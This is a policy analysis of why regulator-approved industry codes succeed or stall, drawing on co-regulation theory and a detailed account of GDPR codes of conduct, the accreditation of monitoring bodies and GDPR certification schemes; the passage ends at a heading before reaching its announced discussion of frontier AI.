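# Why regulator-approved industry codes succeed or stall, and what this means for frontier AI

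## What a regulator-approved code is and how one can fail

A regulator-approved code is a set of detailed rules that an industry drafts, alone or with officials, and that takes legal effect only once a public authority has approved, registered or endorsed it. The code spells out what a broad legal duty, such as keeping personal data secure or protecting children online, means for a particular kind of company. A public or private body checks whether the companies that signed up follow it. The European Union (EU) uses codes in data protection and, more recently, for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The United States and Australia have their own versions. Some codes change what companies do, but companies sign others without changing their behavior, and many drafts are never approved.

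### Why legislatures leave the detail to a code

Writing the detail into the law itself is hard. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite used company accounts as an example. Most countries required "true and fair" accounts, and he observed that the phrase was so loose that an accused company could easily find an eminent accountant to defend its books. A rule precise enough to secure convictions would have to suit both a backyard business and a bank, so legislatures mostly settled for the loose phrase.

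Under a code, the law sets the general duty and people closer to the business write the specifics. *From opt-in to obligation?* (Vander Maelen, 2020), a study of how the EU regulates technology companies, describes a "pacing problem", where products change faster than statutes, and a "knowledge problem", where officials understand the products less well than the people who build them. It argues that each problem makes the other worse. Codes are attractive partly because an industry group can revise them without waiting for a parliament, and its engineers already know where the difficulties lie.

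Money also matters, because no state can afford to inspect everything. Braithwaite reported that the American securities dealers' own association inspected 45% of its members in 1968, while a year later the federal regulator inspected 5.5% of the dealers who did not belong. At an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, head office sent three inspectors for more than a week, twice a year, unannounced, while the health department sent one inspector for one day a year, with notice. These figures are old and count inspections rather than violations found, so they show that private inspection can reach further, but not whether it is tougher.

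Braithwaite himself cautioned that companies may be more able than the state to regulate themselves without being more willing. The obvious danger is that an industry writes itself easy rules. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a review of about 100 sources for the British government, found that industry-written standards on food and alcohol marketing tend to be weak in several countries. In a Canadian programme that industry co-sponsored, parts of the design were lenient enough to undermine its credibility. An industry can also write strict rules on the subjects that suit it and none on the rest, which Vander Maelen calls regulatory bias.

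Still, codes should be compared with laws as they are actually written, and industry can shape those too. Braithwaite quotes a former head of the American drug manufacturers' association who had commented on 60 proposed regulations and boasted that every one adopted a significant part of the association's suggestions. A modest standard can also be worthwhile. McEntaggart and colleagues note that small improvements by many companies can sometimes do more good than large ones by a few.

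### Between self-regulation and direct law

Regulator-approved codes are a form of co-regulation, in which the state sets the duties and keeps the power to enforce them, while industry or private bodies write or check the detailed rules. Co-regulation lies between pure self-regulation and direct state regulation. In pure self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules and the state has no formal role. In direct state regulation, the state writes the detailed rules, inspects firms and punishes violations.

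*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) sets out the best-known theory of this middle ground. It proposes enforced self-regulation, which goes a step further than an industry code because each company writes its own rules. The regulator approves the rules or sends them back, and citizens' groups may comment. The company then sets up its own inspection unit, whose director must tell the regulator whenever management overrules the unit. Failing to report this is a crime. Government inspectors mostly check the work of the companies' inspection units. The self-regulation is "enforced" because the state both requires it and can punish a breach of the company's own rules as a breach of law.

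| Arrangement | Who writes the detail | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The industry | Nothing formal | The British Lion mark for eggs |
| Co-regulation | An industry association, often with officials | Approves or oversees the rules and keeps its powers | An Australian code for computerised supermarket checkouts |
| Enforced self-regulation | Each company | Approves each set of rules and punishes breaches | Roof-control plans in American coal mines |
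| Direct regulation | The state | Writes, inspects, punishes | Britain's Pubs Code Regulations 2016 |

Ayres and Braithwaite expected rules tailored to a single company to be quick to write, because one firm reaches agreement faster than a whole industry does. An industry code loses this advantage because rivals have to agree on it.

Much of the reason companies take part in a code is the backstop, meaning what the regulator can impose if the code fails or a company stays outside it, such as a binding standard, an investigation or a fine. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that a regulator could make its default rules deliberately unpleasant, so that companies have a reason to propose something better.

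Political scientists call the effect of a credible backstop on voluntary behaviour the "shadow of hierarchy", where "hierarchy" means the state's power to decide by legislation or by order. In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl include inducements as well as threats, and stress that a threat's effect depends on how likely companies think the government is to act, and on what they expect it to do. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) found that the prospect of legislation prompted the European paper and PVC industries to regulate themselves, and that it had more influence than damaging publicity on how strict the rules were.

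A threat of legislation can also fail to produce a working code. Meyer, in a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, examined intermodal transport, the movement of freight by a combination of road, rail and ship. Self-regulation failed there even though the European Commission's threat to legislate was credible and the EU institutions had a good deal of control over the private process. In Britain, the government asked pub companies to stop treating their tenants unfairly and set a deadline. When the companies missed it, the government gave them a second chance, and finally legislated. The companies may have learned from the first missed deadline that missing the second would have few consequences.

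### The life of a code

Vander Maelen, returning to the subject in *Articles 40-41 GDPR* (2022), found that EU law has used codes in a wide and inconsistent variety of ways, so no single sequence fits all of them. Most, though, pass through these stages in roughly this order:

1. **Drafting.** A trade association, a group of companies or a panel that officials convene writes the text.
2. **Approval.** The regulator compares the text with the law, then approves it, returns it or refuses it.
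3. **Appointing a checker.** Somebody has to verify compliance. Where the checker is a private body, a public authority usually decides first whether that body is competent and independent enough, a decision known as accreditation.
4. **Joining.** Companies commit themselves to the code.
5. **Monitoring.** The checker audits members, handles complaints or reviews their reports.
6. **Sanction.** The checker warns, suspends or expels a member in breach, or passes the case to the regulator.

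Each stage adds people who could cause the code to fail. In *Governing the shadow of hierarchy*, a study of codes and certificates under the EU's data protection law (GDPR), Medzini (2021) points out that each additional intermediary is another body that an industry can capture or that may fail to hold companies to account.

A code can fail because the regulator never approves it. Under the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which preceded the GDPR, the regulators' joint body formally ruled on only three EU-wide codes. A code can also fail because hardly anyone joins after the regulator approves it. McEntaggart and colleagues cite schemes that failed for lack of members alone, including the food industry's limits on marketing to children.

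A third failure, harder to see from outside, is symbolic compliance, in which companies sign, publish or certify without changing the conduct that the rules are about. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and vendors' executives and concluded that toothless training sessions, audits and paper trails were standing in for real privacy protection. The sociologist Lauren Edelman, whose book on civil rights at work is the subject of the review essay *Let's Talk* (2019), identified three conditions that contribute to symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries between the law and the conduct. A code should reduce the ambiguity, but it helps with measurement only if its drafters write measures into it, and using a private checker adds another intermediary.

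Finally, members may break the rules without penalty. The pub companies' codes, for example, had little effective sanction for members who refused to comply. Weak enforcement also gives compliant companies less reason to stay in a code over time, because they bear costs that their rule-breaking competitors avoid.

A successful code has to do more than get published, and outsiders can measure its success in three ways. The first is uptake, which is the share of eligible companies that have joined and how much of the market they cover. The second is changed conduct, which is a difference in what members do or cause, compared with their own past or with companies outside the code. This comparison matters because a code that attracts only the best-behaved firms may change nobody's behavior. The third is consequences for breach. Braithwaite wanted government auditors to count how often each company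 dismissed, demoted or fined its own violators, and a code's warnings, suspensions, expulsions and referrals can be counted the same way. A count of zero is ambiguous, because everyone may be complying or nobody may be checking.

### The company's sum

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is deciding whether to join a code. Membership costs €40,000 a year in fees, audits and staff time. Each year the company faces a 1% chance of a €2 million fine, an expected cost of €20,000. Membership would cut that chance by 20%, to 0.8%, and the expected cost to €16,000. Joining would therefore save the company €4,000 a year in expected fines and cost it €40,000, so it should stay out unless the customers or legal certainty it would gain are worth at least €36,000 a year.

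In general, joining pays when

*r* × *p* × *F* + *B* > *C*

where *F* is the fine, *p* its yearly probability, *r* the share of that risk which membership removes, *B* every other benefit and *C* the cost of membership. With *B* at zero, the expected fine (*p* × *F*) would have to reach €200,000 before membership paid for itself, ten times the figure in the example. That could mean a fine of €20 million at the same odds, or the same fine at odds of 10%.

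A regulator can also make it riskier to stay outside the code. Suppose it announces that it will inspect non-members first, and their chance of a fine rises to 3%. A non-member now expects to lose €60,000 a year, while a member still expects to lose €16,000. The €44,000 difference covers the fee, even though the code itself is unchanged.

When fines are small or rare, the incentive to comply has to come from customers. British egg producers had this incentive because fear of salmonella had cut their sales. The Lion mark, which requires vaccination and independent audits, now covers about 85% of British eggs. Salmonella has fallen, and in 2018, 83% of consumers strongly associated the mark with quality. A French food-safety scheme also gave its members a logo, but only other businesses recognised it, so members could not charge shoppers more. Both cases come from McEntaggart and colleagues,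 who also warn that designers of such schemes tend to assume, without testing it, that companies act rationally. Small firms may want to comply but lack the staff, and in a close-knit industry a company may join because its peers have.

The same calculation also shows why a stricter code can do less good. Braithwaite, drawing on the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, argues that as a standard tightens, the cost of meeting it climbs steeply while the expected penalty for ignoring it stays about the same, so more companies risk the penalty. If the code is voluntary, fewer companies adopt it.

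### The regulator's side

Approving a code takes regulators' staff time. When American coal companies wrote their own plans for roof control, dust and ventilation, federal officials told Braithwaite that most approvals took a couple of person-days, though an innovative plan could take up to thirty. About 90% of the dust plans were questionnaires that the agency had supplied. A code for a whole industry would probably take much longer to approve. Braithwaite thought general rules were expensive because officials must check each word for the precedent it sets and for any loophole it might open to other companies.

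Approval also constrains the regulator, because a company that followed the approved text exactly has a defence if the regulator later objects to the result. The regulator can protect itself by reserving all its powers, as under the GDPR, where adherence to a code helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not guarantee it. But the more freedom the regulator keeps, the less legal certainty the company gets, which reduces *B* in the company's calculation. I don't think any drafting can remove this conflict; a code can only settle how much freedom the regulator keeps and how much certainty the company gets.

 

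### Four questions to ask of any code

A code can be judged by what a company gains by joining, what it loses by refusing, who checks its compliance, and what follows a breach. A company weighs the first two when deciding whether to join. A code can do well on both and still be hollow, because a company can collect the benefits of membership without changing its conduct if the checking is weak.

McEntaggart and colleagues collected evidence that outside monitors tend to be more lenient when the companies they monitor pay them directly, when they compete with other monitors for the work, and when they have a long relationship with the company. A private code can easily create all three conditions at once. Active monitoring seems necessary for a code to succeed, but it does not guarantee success. One study of the chemical industry's safety programme found no significant fall in accidents after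 outside certification became compulsory.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue for a pyramid of responses to breaches, with persuasion used most often and harsher penalties used more rarely. They claim that regulators with harsher penalties available need to use them less often, because companies settle earlier when they believe the regulator would impose them. For a code, deterrence therefore depends largely on what happens after expulsion. Expulsion is a small threat if it only returns a company to the position of one that never joined, and that position is comfortable.

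## GDPR codes of conduct: slow approval and too few accredited monitors

The EU has provided for codes of conduct in its data protection law twice. Article 27 of the 1995 data protection directive told governments and the European Commission to encourage trade associations to draft codes. An association could ask its national regulator for an opinion on a draft, or send an EU-wide draft to the Article 29 Working Party, the regulators' joint body. The Working Party ruled on three EU-wide codes, approving one for direct marketing in 2003 and turning down one for cloud computing in 2015.

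The directive gave companies little reason to put more effort into codes. An approved code had no legal effect, so a member could not rely on it if a regulator later investigated. Nobody had to check that members followed the code. An EU-wide code also had to fit each country's own law implementing the directive.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, attached legal benefits to approved codes and made monitoring compulsory. More codes followed, but by the summer of 2026 the official register listed only three EU-wide ones.

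### What Articles 40 and 41 provide

Under Article 40 of the GDPR, in *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*, an association or other body that represents controllers or processors may draft a code of conduct. A controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a cloud company does for its customers. A code can cover almost anything in the GDPR, such as security, children's data, reporting of data breaches, or pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers so that the data no longer point directly to a person.

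The association submits its draft to a national data protection authority, which must approve it if it finds that the code provides "sufficient appropriate safeguards". A code that covers one country needs no further approval. If the code covers processing in several countries, the authority must ask the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of all EU data protection authorities, for an opinion before approving it. The Commission can then give the code "general validity" throughout the EU, but the code needs this only to support data transfers to other parts of the world.

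The EDPB has eight weeks to give its opinion, with a possible extension. But Article 40 sets no time limit for the national authority, which does most of the review work.

Approval gives a code's members some benefits. A company can use its membership as evidence that it meets its GDPR duties. This matters most to processors, because the GDPR requires their customers to choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees. An authority considering a fine must also take membership into account. A company outside the GDPR's reach can receive personal data from the EU by joining a code with general validity and making binding commitments to follow it.

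These benefits are limited. An authority must consider membership when it sets a fine, but it need not lower the fine. In their 2017 guidelines on fines, the authorities warned that breaking a code can be a sign of negligence or intent, so a careless member could end up worse off than a company that never joined. Approval also does not reduce the authorities' powers or bind the courts. Under a code that German authorities had approved, German credit bureaus kept records of people's discharge from insolvency for three years, while the public insolvency register deleted them after six months. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that the bureaus could not keep the records longer than the register did, and that a code could not justify a result that the GDPR ruled out.

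In June 2019, more than a year after the GDPR began to apply, the EDPB finished its guidance on how authorities should judge draft codes, *Guidelines 1/2019 on Codes of Conduct and Monitoring Bodies under Regulation 2016/679* (2019). One test is whether a code adds anything to the GDPR. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis, writing about the draft guidelines, said a code should not just restate the regulation. The Dutch Data Pro Code, for example, tries to pass this test by turning the GDPR's open standards into practical information for IT companies that process data for others, according to the National Law Review.

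### The EU Cloud Code of Conduct

The cloud code that the Working Party turned down in 2015 later became the first EU-wide code approved under the GDPR. The Commission had promised a code for cloud providers in its 2012 cloud strategy and convened an industry group, which wrote the early drafts. After 2015 the industry rewrote the text to fit the GDPR.

By April 2019, SCOPE Europe, the Brussels subsidiary of the German self-regulation association SRIW, was already monitoring the code and seeking official accreditation. The two organisations responded to the EDPB's consultation in *EDPB Codes of Conduct Guidelines* (2019). SCOPE Europe could not yet be accredited because the EDPB had not finished its guidelines and Belgium, whose authority was handling the code, had no accreditation requirements. The Belgian draft requirements went to the EDPB in 2020.

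In May 2021 the EDPB gave favourable opinions on the EU Cloud Code and on a code from the association of Cloud Infrastructure Service Providers in Europe (CISPE). The Belgian authority approved the EU Cloud Code on 20 May 2021, according to JD Supra's *First EU-wide Codes of Conduct for Cloud services*, and accredited SCOPE Europe the same day. That was nearly six years after the Working Party's refusal and three years after the GDPR took effect.

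Large providers, including Microsoft, Google and IBM, have put cloud services under the code. Each monitor must keep a register of the companies or services that follow its code, but the EDPB's register, the only official source that covers all the codes, gives no membership figures.

| EU-wide code | Authority in charge | Dates | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cloud Code of Conduct | Belgium | Working Party refusal, 2015; approval, 20 May 2021 | SCOPE Europe |
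| CISPE's code for cloud infrastructure | France | EDPB opinion, May 2021; monitors accredited June to October 2021 | EY CertifyPoint, LNE, Bureau Veritas Italia |
| Code for service providers in clinical research | France | Submitted March 2021; sent to the EDPB February 2024 | The owner's supervisory committee |

The clinical research code belongs to EUCROF, a federation of companies that run drug trials for pharmaceutical firms. According to the German blog datenschutz notizen, the code spent nearly three years with the French authority before that authority sent a draft decision to the EDPB. These dates show that most of the time passes before the EDPB's eight-week period starts. They don't show who was slow, because an authority may spend months waiting for an association to revise its text.

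### Accreditation of monitoring bodies

In an opinion published by Poland's authority, UODO, the EDPB held that an authority can approve a code for private companies only if the code names a monitoring body and the authority has accredited it. Article 41(1) says that an accredited body "may" monitor compliance, which, read alone, would let an authority approve a code without a private monitor and do the checking itself. But Article 40(4) calls the monitoring "mandatory" and requires each code to contain mechanisms that let the accredited body do it.

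This interpretation fits the text, but it means a code cannot proceed without a willing monitor. Article 42 allows the authority itself to issue data protection certificates to companies, but Article 41 has no equivalent for monitoring codes.

To win accreditation, a body must show that it is independent, knows the subject and has no conflicts of interest. It also needs procedures for deciding which companies are eligible, checking their compliance and handling complaints from the public. Each national authority had to turn these conditions into detailed requirements and submit a draft to the EDPB. Until it had finished this step, it could not accredit a monitor, and so it could not approve a code for private companies. EDPB records show an opinion on Spain's draft in January 2020. The EDPB dealt with Italy's draft that May, the Netherlands' that July, and the Czech and Slovak drafts in July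 2021. Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD (2022), published its requirements in January 2022. Croatia's draft reached the EDPB only in early 2023, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, took almost six years to adopt its requirements, finishing in April 2024.

The EDPB said it reviewed every set of requirements to make monitors competent, consistent and independent throughout the EU, but differences remain. SRIW's *Report on the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), written for the Commission's review of the GDPR, says that the requirements have similar aims in each country but different details and wording, and that German states may interpret Germany's requirements differently. A monitor working in several countries has to adapt its procedures to each set of requirements and sometimes translate its documents.

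Article 41(6) exempts public bodies from the monitoring requirement, so an authority can approve a code for them without a monitor. Germany's code for notaries has no monitor because notaries there count as public bodies.

When a member breaks the code, the monitor must take appropriate action, which can include suspending or expelling the member, and must tell the data protection authority what action it took and why. An expelled company therefore loses its membership, and the authority also learns its name and what it did. The EDPB's register does not record suspensions or expulsions, so it does not show how often they happen.

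### Why few bodies want to be monitors

A monitor has to pay for most of its work before it knows how many members it will have. SRIW's *Developing Codes of Conduct and Monitoring at scale* (2023) explains that a monitor must build a separate framework and procedures for each code. It must also be accredited, and some authorities charge a fee for this. SRIW's *GDPR's 5th Anniversary Resumée* (2023) puts the fees for approval or accreditation at up to €50,000 per procedure and adds that procedures take "rather years than weeks". During that time the monitor has little to sell, because the code is not yet approved.

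Some invented figures show why size matters. Suppose a monitor's expert staff, complaints procedure and insurance cost €300,000 a year, however many members the code has, and checking each member costs another €5,000. To break even, it must charge each member

fee = *K* / *n* + *v*

where *K* is the fixed cost, *n* the number of members and *v* the cost of checking one of them. With 100 members the fee is €8,000 a year. It rises to €15,000 with 30 members and to €35,000 with ten. A company that joins mainly to reduce a small risk of a fine might pay €8,000 but will probably refuse to pay €35,000. As members leave, the fee rises for those who stay. A code for a small trade in a small country may never reach the size at which its monitor can charge a fee that members will accept.

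Monitoring several codes would spread the cost, but few bodies do it. The EDPB's *Codes of conduct* register and its other pages name about 22 monitoring bodies, and only three of them monitor more than one code. Austrian Standards plus, a subsidiary of Austria's standards institute, monitors codes for insurance brokers, bookkeepers and direct marketers. IDR Datenschutz-Compliance also monitors the first two. SCOPE Europe monitors the EU Cloud Code and the Dutch Data Pro Code, and is the only listed body that monitors codes approved in two different countries.

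Under Article 83(4) of the GDPR, an authority can also fine a monitor that fails to act against a member's breach. The maximum is €10 million or 2% of the monitor's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a monitor that earns €500,000 a year, that is 20 times its turnover. A real fine would have to be proportionate and would almost certainly be far lower, but an insurer or a cautious parent company may judge the risk by the maximum.

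SRIW also warns that a monitor's public list of members amounts to a statement that those companies follow the code. If a customer relies on the list and loses money, it is unclear whether they can sue the monitor. The law in some fields caps auditors' liability, and SRIW wants something similar for monitors. The request is self-interested, since SRIW's subsidiary would benefit, but the legal uncertainty would put off any new monitor.

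Big testing and audit firms can still afford to monitor codes, and so can industry associations. The firms already have the staff and can treat a code as a sideline. CISPE's three monitors are such firms, and KPMG monitors a Polish hospital code. Associations can monitor their own codes. Luxembourg's CNPD, for example, accepts an internal department of the code's owner as a monitor if it meets the accreditation conditions. In the register, the boards or committees of Austria's internet providers' association and of EUCROF monitor their own organisations' codes. Spain's advertising self-regulator uses its own jury, the Dutch association of energy grid operators names itself as monitor, and SCOPE Europe is listed as both owner and monitor of the EU Cloud Code.

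Both arrangements carry the risk of lenient checking that McEntaggart and colleagues described. CISPE's members can choose among three firms, which presumably compete for their fees. An internal monitor has no competitor, but its owner's members may be its only source of income. The unusual threat of a fine for inaction is meant to counter this risk. It discourages bodies from becoming monitors, but it also gives those that do a reason to be strict.

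### How many codes there are

In its second report on the GDPR, published in July 2024, the Commission counted two approved EU-wide codes, both for cloud services, and six national ones (reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2024)357*, 2024).

The national figure was too low even then. The EDPB's older list included seven national codes from between October 2021 and May 2023. One was the Spanish pharmaceutical industry's code for clinical trials, which replaced an earlier code, according to Global Compliance News. Italy's authority had also accredited monitors for three other codes, one for commercial information companies in 2021 and one each for job agencies and telemarketing in early 2024, which brings the total to at least ten.

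The EDPB's register of codes of conduct had 39 entries in June 2026, and the Slovak version, *Kódexy správania*, still had 39 in August. At least seven entries are national accreditation requirements rather than codes, such as Ireland's and Greece's, and the German credit bureaus' code appears twice. At least 27 entries are separate codes, three EU-wide and 24 national.

Austria has six of those 24 national codes, Italy four, and Germany and Poland three each, so four countries account for two thirds of them. The rest come from the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Belgium, Denmark and Luxembourg. The codes cover trades as different as smart-meter operators and small medical practices. Five are for public bodies that need no monitor: German notaries, Belgian notaries, Danish parish councils, a Portuguese port authority and a Portuguese association of municipalities.

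The register of codes can show that associations finished drafting them, but not that the codes make anyone's data safer. Showing that would require comparing members with non-members on measures such as complaints, data breaches or fines. After the EDPB's first two opinions, Vander Maelen argued in Leibniz-HBI's *Der Bedarf an theoretischer und empirischer Forschung zu den DSGVO-Verhaltenskodizes* that codes were coming into use faster than researchers were studying them, and that this gap urgently needed closing.

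### Why there are so few

The Commission's report gives three explanations from stakeholders: burdensome requirements, including the need for an accredited monitor; lack of engagement from the authorities; and lengthy approval. The most detailed evidence for all three comes from SRIW, which earns its income from codes. SRIW also submitted evidence for the Commission's report, so the report is not fully independent confirmation of SRIW's claims. Other industry groups have made similar complaints. In its *Response to public consultation on draft EDPB Guidelines on codes of conduct* (2019), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE objected that every existing code was national, which fragmented the market. The market researchers' and direct marketers' associations joined SRIW in EU Cloud CoC's *5 YEARS OF GDPR*, which states that authorities do not meet the GDPR's time limits in practice.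 All of these groups represent companies that codes would regulate or bodies that would run them.

Public bodies are exempt from the monitor requirement, yet they account for only five of the 24 national codes. This suggests that finding a monitor is not the main obstacle, but the evidence is weak because public bodies also have less to gain from a code. Several countries do not fine their public authorities under the GDPR, so a code's effect on fines does not matter to those authorities.

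The register would not show a shortage of monitors. An authority cannot approve a private-sector code without a monitor, so codes that failed for this reason are not listed. SRIW's account of fees, delays and differing national rules is plausible, but nobody has published a count of the drafts that associations abandoned for lack of a monitor.

Disputes over which authority is in charge can delay a code for years. SRIW, which has taken part in several approvals, reports that authorities interpreted the criteria differently, and that some procedures stalled or stopped because the authorities could not agree on which of them was responsible. This mostly affects codes that cross borders, and would help to explain why there are eight national codes for every EU-wide one. The problem also arises within Germany, where the states have their own authorities. SRIW's 2011 code for street-level imagery,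 the *Geodatenkodex*, has been revised for the GDPR, but in 2023 SRIW wrote that it would be cumbersome even to determine which authority, in Germany or in Europe, should consider it. Companies can still sign up to the code, with SRIW itself as the monitor, but it remains self-regulation without official effect.

SRIW would let a code's owner choose the authority, and argues that the EDPB's compulsory opinion is enough of a safeguard against owners picking the most lenient one. Elsewhere in the same submission, it argues that the opinion is not binding and that the national authority may depart from it, which weakens its case for the safeguard. But if an authority departs from an opinion, another authority can ask the EDPB for a binding decision. The safeguard is therefore stronger than SRIW's second argument implies, which would make it less risky to let owners choose.

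Authorities also disagree about substance. The German digital industry association Bitkom drafted a code for pseudonymisation that stalled because authorities took different positions, according to Gerald Spindler's editorial in SRIW's 2023 collection. Spindler, a law professor who chaired SRIW's advisory board, gives no details of the disagreement. But the law was unsettled at the time. The Court of Justice ruled only in September 2025 on when pseudonymised data count as personal data for a company that receives them. If the authorities had approved Bitkom's code before that ruling, they might have had to withdraw or rewrite it.

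A related complaint is that some authorities do not want to approve a code on a subject until the EDPB has issued guidelines on it, which SRIW says happened to codes under negotiation. If so, associations can finish their codes only after the guidelines are out, even in the areas where companies most want a code. By then the guidelines already cover many of the same questions, and they apply to everyone for free.

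All three approved EU-wide codes are for companies that sell services to other businesses and handle data for them. A hospital group choosing a cloud provider, or a drug company choosing a firm to run a trial, must make sure the provider protects personal data. A code lets the provider give every customer the same answer, so the benefit comes mostly from sales, and the small effect on fines matters less. Most companies that deal directly with the public have no such customers, and few people choose a shop because of its data protection code.

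Several national codes cover businesses whose basic practices are legally contentious, such as credit scoring, telemarketing and the sale of address lists. These codes suggest that companies also benefit from having an authority agree in writing to how they work, for example how long they can store a record. The 2023 judgment on the German credit bureaus made that agreement less valuable by showing that a court can overrule it.

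Companies also have easier ways to show compliance than joining a code. One is to use standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms the Commission writes in advance. In 2021 it issued a set for controllers and processors, and its 2024 report describes the clauses as ready-made and easy to implement. Companies can use them without an association, a monitor or approval. According to the report, some companies, mainly small and medium-sized ones, use the clauses in whole or in part, while most larger companies that don't use them prefer their own contracts, which don't require a code either.

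Substitutes probably matter most for data transfers abroad, where companies can use another set of standard clauses or rely on a Commission decision that a country's law protects data well enough. A transfer code must meet every requirement for an ordinary EU-wide code and also receive general validity from the Commission. Its monitor must be established in the European Economic Area and meet additional accreditation requirements, according to JD Supra's summary of the EDPB's 2022 guidelines. The EDPB's register lists all three EU-wide codes as codes for companies already subject to the GDPR, so none supports transfers in its approved form, although the owners of both cloud codes had plans to add this. A company needs a legal basis for its transfers now, and a code may take years, although SRIW reasonably argues that codes would be more durable because courts have struck down Commission decisions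 on other countries.

None of these explanations accounts for the differences between countries. The articles, the rewards and the standard clauses are the same in Austria as in the countries with no code on the register, yet Austria has at least six. Three of those belong to trade sections of the Austrian Economic Chamber, which businesses must join by law. These sections already have budgets and speak for their whole trades, so they don't have to recruit members before they start drafting. Austrian codes also share monitors, which lowers the cost of each code. This is an untested inference from the register, but the quality of the associations and the attitude of the national authority seem to matter as much as the law does.

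The rewards for having a code and the available substitutes probably determine how many associations start one, while the approval process determines how many finish. SRIW works with associations that have already started, so its evidence is almost entirely about the second stage. It would not include an industry that saw the GDPR's modest benefits and never began. Faster approval would help the codes now in the queue, but would do less to bring in trades that see no point in having one.

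### The case for strict authorities

Authorities have good reasons to review codes carefully. If they approve a weak code, every member can cite it for years, and any authority that investigates a member must take that membership into account. A lenient code in one country would also attract companies from elsewhere if it applied across borders. SRIW itself accepts that the EDPB's review exists to prevent a race to the bottom.

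Some of SRIW's proposals would reverse the burden of proof. SRIW wants authorities to approve a code unless they can show that it conflicts with the GDPR, and its 2023 paper suggested treating a missed deadline as approval. Article 40(5) instead requires the authority to find that a code contains sufficient safeguards before approving it. Under these proposals, an understaffed authority would approve codes by default, and SRIW acknowledges that authorities lack resources for monitoring and enforcement.

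SRIW has a stronger case on amendments. It objects that some authorities want an EDPB opinion on every change to an EU-wide code, even an editorial one. Article 40(7) supports those authorities, since it covers any "amendment or extension" without an exception for small ones. But requiring an opinion each time undermines one of the main attractions of a code, which is that an industry can revise it quickly. A code owner who expects another review by all the EU's authorities may leave an outdated clause alone.

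The Commission partly agreed with industry in a 2024 report. It called for clear timelines and more transparency, and said that authorities should encourage codes more actively and work with the associations that write them. It did not propose a binding deadline.

The European Commission's later proposals to simplify the GDPR would change little here either. In May 2025 it proposed that codes and certificates should also take into account the needs of small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the small-business category but have fewer than 750 employees. The Digital Omnibus, a wider package of changes to EU digital law that it proposed in November 2025, would leave the procedures for approving codes and accrediting monitors as they are. Neither proposal would set a time limit for national authorities, cap a monitor's liability or let an authority approve a private-sector code without a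 monitor.

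## GDPR certification: seals that took years to reach the market

The GDPR also lets companies have an outsider vouch for them through certification. An accredited body assesses a particular use of personal data, such as an online shop's customer accounts, and issues a certificate if that use meets approved criteria. Nobody in the EU could issue a GDPR certificate until October 2022, more than four years after the law took effect. Certification ought to have been quicker to launch than codes, because a company can apply alone, without waiting for its competitors to agree on a text.

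### Who does what under Articles 42 and 43

Every certification scheme has an owner, who writes the criteria. Almost any kind of organization can be an owner. Examples include the French law firm Lexing, the German testing company TÜV NORD CERT, and Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD.

A public authority then approves the criteria. For a national scheme, the country's data protection authority decides after the EDPB gives its opinion. For an EU-wide scheme, the EDPB approves the criteria, and the scheme becomes a European Data Protection Seal.

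The owner usually leaves the assessing to certification bodies, which are mostly audit and testing firms. Article 43 requires these bodies to be accredited, and each country chooses whether the data protection authority, the national accreditation body, or both will do it. A national accreditation body checks whether a country's laboratories, inspectors and certifiers are competent. It accredits GDPR certifiers under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, together with extra requirements from the data protection authority. Luxembourg's data protection authority accredits certifiers itself, while Italy leaves this to its accreditation body, Accredia. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Study on GDPR Data Protection Certification Mechanisms*, the Commission's 2019 study of Articles 42 and 43 warned that such differences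 could lead auditing methods to diverge and countries to refuse to recognise each other's certificates.

The certificate covers a processing operation, meaning something a company does with personal data, not the company as a whole. A bank with a certificate for its mobile app may still mishandle its payroll data. The owner of the Europrivacy scheme presents this as an advantage because a company can certify its most important operations first and add others step by step. Under *Article 42 Certification*, a certificate lasts at most three years, and the certifier or the authority must withdraw it if the operation no longer meets the criteria.

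The legal benefits are much the same as for a code. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, tells companies in its leaflet *GDPR Certification* that a certificate can reduce the severity of a sanction if they can show the measures they actually took, but does not guarantee they will avoid one.

### Why the steps cannot overlap

The CNPD approves a certifier for one named scheme at a time, so the scheme's criteria must exist before a certifier can apply. This order is hard to avoid, because the accreditor has to judge whether the applicant can test operations against those criteria. Companies then have to wait for an accredited certifier, because a certificate from anyone else has no effect under Article 42.

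Accreditation is also slow, and a certification firm, like a code's monitoring body, cannot sell its services until it is accredited. The CNPD first decides whether the application is mature enough to examine, then audits the applicant. If the audit finds major problems that would take more than four months to fix, the procedure ends and the applicant has to start again. The CNPD aims to finish within six months of an application. An approval lasts five years, with a yearly audit, and a firm that wants to certify under a second scheme needs a second approval.

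The formal dates can make approval of the criteria look quick. According to CNIL's *Deliberation 2025 064 du 10 juillet 2025* (2025), Lexing formally applied to the CNIL, the French authority, on 20 January 2025. The CNIL sent the file to the EDPB ten days later, received a favourable opinion in April and approved the scheme on 10 July. Ten days is very little time to examine a complete set of criteria, so the CNIL had probably done much of its work before the formal application. The EDPB's review can also be demanding. In July 2025 it made 26 recommendations on TÜV NORD's criteria, according to PPC Land's *European board requires 26 changes to German data privacy certification*.

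By January 2026, approved schemes existed in only six EU countries, according to the map in *Certifications RGPD et Loi informatique et libertés* (2026) from CNIL, the French authority.

### Europrivacy

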